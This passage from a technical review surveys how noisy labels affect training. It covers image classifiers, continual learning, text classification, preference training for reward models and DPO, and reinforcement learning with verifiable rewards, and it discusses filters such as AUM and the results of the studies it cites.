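This appears to conflict with the finding by Maini and colleagues that networks are slow to forget rare examples. However, Maini and colleagues continued training on the same classes, while Kozal and colleagues introduced new ones. EARL is used when new classes are introduced, so its pauses may raise the losses of rare clean examples as well as mislabelled ones, and the average loss gap wouldn't reveal this.

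The harm from rejecting unusual clean examples depends on the size of the buffer. Kozal and colleagues chose which examples to store by how early in training the network settled on the right label, a rough substitute for the memorisation score. With 500 stored examples from CIFAR-100, keeping the earliest-learned examples gave 25.9% accuracy, against 22.1% for reservoir sampling and 17.3% for keeping the latest-learned ones. A small buffer has little room for unusual examples, so a filter that rejects them along with the wrong labels may do little harm, or even help.

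That also makes EARL's entry rule harder to interpret, because choosing low-loss examples should favour typical pictures as well as clean labels, and typical pictures improved a small buffer even without noise. EARL's preference for high-loss examples from earlier tasks seems to contradict this finding, but it applies only to examples that passed the strict entry rule, so they are unlikely to be extreme.

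Ding, Xu and Ji (2026) proved in *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* that a simple network can forget an early task even if it replays all past data with correct labels. This happens when irrelevant content in the inputs of later tasks outweighs the features that identify the early task's classes.

In principle, unusual examples should become more valuable as the buffer grows, because the typical ones become redundant. In Kozal and colleagues' experiments, the disadvantage of storing the latest-learned examples shrank with larger buffers. But when they reserved a tenth of each task's space for such examples, accuracy changed by less than 0.4 points, even with 20,000 stored pictures, and every change was smaller than the variation between runs. With noisy labels, the reserved space would also take in mislabelled examples, since a network learns those late too.

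## Do the same dynamics appear in language models?

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers. Language models learn from several kinds of training signal, and what counts as a wrong label differs between them.

| Training | What serves as the label | Example of a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Text classification | A class | "Negative" on a favourable film review |
| Pretraining | The next token (a word or part of one) | A misprint |
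| Preference training | Which of two answers is better | A mark against the better answer |
| Reinforcement learning | The reference answer that earns a reward | An incorrect reference answer |

The idea of a wrong label fits pretraining least well. After "The bird sat on the", both "branch" and "roof" are reasonable, so a high loss on a token often means only that the text could have continued differently. The evidence is also thin, because none of the studies discussed here corrupted a known share of the tokens in ordinary text and followed them through training. *Reason to Rote* comes closest. Its models fit the correct sums before the incorrect ones, but a sum has only one right answer, so the result may not carry over to ordinary text.

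### The area under the margin on text

Talukdar, Dagar and colleagues (2021), in *Training Dynamic based data filtering may not work for NLP datasets*, tested AUM on SST-2, which has phrases from film reviews labelled positive or negative, and CoLA, which has sentences labelled grammatically acceptable or unacceptable. They flipped some labels at random and fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pre-trained language model. AUM caught about 60% to 65% of the flipped labels, but it also removed many correct ones. The table gives accuracy on SST-2 from single runs. With the original labels, accuracy was about 87.9%.

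| Labels flipped | No filter | Flagged examples removed | Flagged labels flipped back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85.4% | 85.9% | 85.8% |
| 40% | 82.7% | 84.3% | 86.0% |

Even 40% noise lowered the model's score by only about five points, so a filter had little to recover. These results use the 90th percentile of the threshold samples as the cut-off. On the original datasets, the usual 99th percentile consistently gave worse results than no filtering.

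Talukdar and colleagues suggest that AUM suits images because pictures of one class resemble each other more than they resemble other classes. In CoLA, however, sentences with opposite labels can share most of their words. For example, most sentences in a group about a boy playing the piano are acceptable, and the model seems to rely on the shared words and favour "acceptable" for the whole group. "Is whether he played the piano known?" is correctly labelled unacceptable, but its AUM is −0.29. They base this explanation on reading examples by hand and caution that it shows only a correlation.

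The number of classes may matter too. The original rule assigns a third of the examples in a two-class dataset to the made-up class. Suppose 3,000 positive reviews have no label errors before the rule is applied, and the network has learned only how often they carry each label. Then 2,000 are labelled "positive" and 1,000 are in the made-up class, so the margin is +0.69 for the clean examples and −0.69 for the threshold samples, a distance of 1.4. With ten classes, the distance would be 4.6. At 40% noise, it would be 0.4 with two classes and 3.6 with ten. A high percentile of the threshold samples' AUMs could therefore exceed the AUM of many clean examples in any two-class dataset, including one of images.

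*DynClean* (2025) had more success with named-entity recognition, the task of finding names in text and classifying them as people, places and so on. Its training labels come from matching text against a knowledge base. This can give a name the wrong type, such as "person" for an organisation called Washington, or miss a name that the knowledge base lacks, such as "Tamil".

The method treats each short stretch of text as an example and computes its AUM. It makes two sets of threshold samples, one from stretches labelled as names and one from the rest, and sets a separate cut-off for each. The table gives F1 scores for RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model. "Selective training" uses only some of the stretches without a name label, so the model trains on fewer missed names.

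| Dataset | Original labels | Original labels, selective training | Cleaned with AUM from ordinary training | Cleaned with AUM from selective training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL03 | 76.1% | 80.7% | 78.6% | 85.5% |
| WikiGold | 51.4% | 53.8% | 53.7% | 60.1% |
| WNUT16 | 51.3% | 51.6% | 51.4% | 54.5% |

The paper reports gains of 3.19 to 8.95 points, though its table shows a slightly larger gain on CoNLL03. Most of the gain disappears when the AUM comes from ordinary training, so the filter works much better if something else has already limited the damage from wrong labels.

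*DynClean* also compares the margin with the average probability of the assigned label, which the original AUM paper does not do. Using the average probability instead lowered F1 by 1.3 to 2.2 points on four datasets. Both scores are averages over training, so the margin itself seems to help a little here.

Several differences could explain why AUM did better on names than on reviews. The knowledge base found only 64% of the names in CoNLL03's test set, so there were many more wrong labels to correct. A missed name also tends to appear in the same kinds of sentence as other names, which gives the model evidence against the wrong label. In CoLA, by contrast, a change of word order can reverse the correct label. Tuning alone is an unlikely explanation because both studies tuned their cut-offs. EARL's gains on text tasks from the GLUE benchmark also suggest that text itself is not the obstacle.

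### Flipped preferences

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt. A reward model gives each answer a score, and the margin is the preferred answer's score minus the other's. The loss is ln(1 + exp(−margin)), as in the one-step calculation for two classes. At any moment, ranking pairs from highest to lowest loss therefore gives the same order as ranking them from lowest to highest margin.

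Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model itself, without a separate reward model. Its margin is

β [ln(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − ln(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))]

where y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the other one and β is a constant. The model in training gives an answer probability π, and a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the starting model, gives it π_ref. With such a copy, every margin starts at zero, and a filter has nothing to use until training has begun.

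Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) flipped 20% or 40% of preference pairs at random and trained reward models on them (*Two Minds Better Than One*). When 40% were flipped, 78% of the 40% of pairs with the highest loss were flipped pairs. Recall was also 78%, because the number of flagged pairs equalled the number of flipped ones. These figures are only a rough measure of how well loss detects wrong preferences, because public preference data already contain errors and a random flip sometimes corrects one.

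Their own method applies Co-teaching to two reward models and presents the pairs in each epoch from easy to hard. Precision rose to 83%. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a separate test for reward models, after training on HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
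| One model selecting for itself | 71.2% | 70.4% | 67.6% |
| Easy-to-hard order, no filter | 73.7% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| Two models, no ordering | 75.1% | 74.1% | 72.3% |
| Two models with ordering | 77.6% | 76.2% | 74.4% |

The complete method gained 11.1 points without added flips and 9.9 points with 40% added flips, so removing added flips cannot explain most of the improvement. With 40% added flips, accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF pairs rose by only 1.1 points.

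These results show that flipped pairs have higher losses, but not that the model fits correct pairs first. Jiazheng Zhang and colleagues report that "robust" pairs train faster, but they define robust pairs as the half with the lowest average loss, so the result is partly circular.

Training may also leave little time to observe whether a model learns correct labels before wrong ones. *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a commercial language model, found that reward models memorise so much that their performance collapses in a second epoch over the same data. A filter would then have only one useful measurement of each preference pair, as in a single-pass stream.

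*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) begins with ordinary DPO because the early margins are unreliable. It then measures how many standard deviations each margin is from a running average, and uses the result to decide how much to reinforce the pair, reverse it or treat it as a tie. Averaged over 57 combinations of model, dataset and test, the method won 60.5% of comparisons against ordinary DPO, while the next-best method won 55.5%. But a margin can be below average and still positive, so the method may treat some correct pairs as flipped, much as CNLL's average-loss cut-off removes labels from clean data.

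Hard preference pairs can be mistaken for mislabeled ones, just as hard images can. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) trained models on pairs whose two answers had similar quality scores and found slow learning and small margins, which are also signs of a flipped label. In simulations, one setting of the method in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reversed between 27% and 85% of the flipped comparisons, depending on how clear-cut they were, and discarded almost no clean ones.

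A low margin can also reflect real disagreement between people. In *No Preference Left Behind* (2024), DPO raised the margins of majority preferences, while those of minority preferences stayed negative and kept falling. A filter based on margins would remove the minority's preferences as errors.

The gradient explanation of early learning may need changes to apply to preferences. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) shift a model's weights slightly in the direction that most lowers the average margin of a mini-batch. They found that corrupted pairs were more common among those whose margins fell the most, but if flipped pairs push against the clean majority, the shift should raise their margins. This may be because partly memorised pairs are easy to disturb, which would resemble the forgetting of wrong labels in a replay buffer, but they did not test this.

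### Wrong answers in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several solutions to a problem. Each solution gets a reward of 1 if it ends in the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO, a common training algorithm, turns each reward into a score by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight solutions match the reference, those two score +1.73 and the other six score −0.58. Training makes solutions with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

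If the reference answer is wrong, the correct solutions may be among the six that training discourages. If none of the eight solutions matches the reference, every score is zero and the problem has almost no effect. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu et al., 2026) therefore distinguishes active wrong reference answers, which the model sometimes produces, from inactive ones, which it never produces.

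In one experiment, a four-billion-parameter model was trained on 800 mathematics problems with 10% to 90% of the reference answers corrupted. The model was counted as correct on a problem if its most common answer was the true one. With half of the reference answers corrupted, accuracy rose at a similar rate on clean and corrupted problems early in training, but later lagged on the corrupted ones. This resembles the behaviour of the image classifiers that at first predicted the true class of mislabelled pictures.

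Their theorem describes a similar competition between shared and private signals. Let γ measure how much learning from a clean problem helps with a corrupted one, and let G_c and G_n be the average strength of the training signal from clean and corrupted problems. Correct answers gain ground if the noise rate is below

γG_c / (γG_c + G_n)

With equal signals, the limit is 50% when γ = 1 and 33% when γ = 0.5. The theorem also assumes that the model prefers the true answer to the wrong one before training, so pre-training provides part of the advantage.

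The active noise in this experiment was unusual because the wrong answer could change during training. Yang and colleagues replaced the correct answer with a wrong one that the model had just produced. An annotator's mistake stays fixed, so it might be easier to memorise.

They also tested the small-loss criterion. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests with half of the reference answers corrupted. The model scored 24.8% before training.

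| Method | Active wrong answers | Inactive wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.5% | 36.1% |
| With small-loss selection | 18.1% | 36.6% |
| With random selection | 34.8% | 38.0% |
| With label replacement | 41.9% | 44.9% |

Low loss is a poor guide here because it often means that the solutions to a problem were all right or all wrong, which leaves nothing to learn. The paper's own method, in the last row, replaces a reference answer with the model's most common answer if that answer has stayed the same over time and become more frequent.

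Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found almost the opposite of early learning. They used the starting model's own mistakes as reference answers. Earlier work had used such data to argue that reinforcement learning tolerates wrong answers, but at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. Zhu and Kang removed those and trained one model on the remaining 12,769 problems and another on clean data. The first model earned 149% more reward on the wrong answers, because it already tended to produce them, but its final accuracy was 8.5 to 10 points lower than the second model's.

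The two studies measured different things. Zhu and Kang did train on mixtures, and accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers and by 9.8 points with 100%. But they compared rewards between entirely wrong data and entirely clean data, so correct and wrong examples did not compete in the same run. The comparison shows that the wrong answers were easier to fit, but not which kind a model would fit first in a mixture. The order probably depends on which answers the model already treats as likely. A wrong answer that it often gives starts with an advantage that a random wrong label on a picture doesn't have.

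Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of human errors in a dataset for translating questions into database queries. They checked 600 training examples and corrected 372. Training on the corrected version raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points across five models. A correction method designed for noisy rewards did not help consistently.

Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty that even a data stream lacks, because the model generates its own training data. The problems may stay the same, but the solutions change as the model learns. A wrong reference answer can start to affect training only once the model begins to produce it, or stop affecting training later. Rewards measured for the same problem at different times therefore come from different solutions, so their average over training is harder to interpret than the AUM of a fixed image.

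### Learning a weaker model's mistakes

Labels increasingly come from other models, whose errors follow patterns. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The strong models usually did better than their supervisors but worse than strong models trained on true labels. In preference training, accuracy could rise and then fall within a single epoch as the strong model learned to imitate its supervisor's errors. The model had seen each pair of responses only once, so the fall was not due to memorising individual labels.

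An invented example shows why such errors are hard to filter. A weak model labels 1,000 film reviews, 200 of them sarcastic, and gets 80% right. The last two columns apply the factor 1 − 2τ from the one-step calculation separately to each kind of review.

| Errors | Wrong labels, plain reviews | Wrong labels, sarcastic reviews | Push towards true class, plain | Push towards true class, sarcastic |
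|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20% | 20% | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Systematic | 0% | 100% | +1.0 | −1.0 |

When sarcastic reviews are mislabelled at random, the correctly labelled ones keep the margins of the mislabelled ones low. When the errors are systematic and every sarcastic review is labelled positive, the model can learn that sarcastic praise is positive, and the wrong labels then have low losses and high margins. If someone corrected ten of them, a filter would probably flag those ten correct labels as errors. Systematic errors of this kind are an extreme form of the asymmetric noise that makes AUM's cut-off fail.

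A strong model can make the same mistake as its supervisor without imitating it, though, because both may fail on the same hard question even when trained on true labels. A test for imitation therefore has to compare the strong model's errors with those it makes after training on true labels.

Later studies test related errors, though not this exact setting. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Youngjae Cho and colleagues flipped preferences based on answer length, creating a bias towards short answers. When at least 20% were flipped, a method designed for noisy preferences did worse than ordinary DPO, while their own method declined more gradually. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that models can learn to rely on length even when the flips are random. With half of the pairs randomly swapped, which leaves no information about preferences, reward models still tended to rank answers by length.

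Filters can sometimes remove systematic errors. A knowledge base that lacks "Tamil" misses the name every time, yet *DynClean* removed many errors of this kind, probably because pre-training and other names in the data gave the model evidence against the labels. A strong model may likewise have learned enough about sarcasm that its predictions contradict a weak supervisor's wrong labels before it learns to imitate them. None of these studies separately tracked how well a strong model fit its supervisor's correct and incorrect labels, so it is unclear how long a filter would have to catch the errors before the model learned them.

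Without such outside knowledge, we cannot tell from noisy labels how many of them are wrong. If 70% of annotators prefer the longer of two similar answers, the longer answer may be better and 30% of the labels wrong, or the shorter one may be better and 70% wrong. *CleanRM* (2026) notes that such error rates are generally impossible to identify from noisy feedback alone, and therefore uses a small set of preferences known to be correct.
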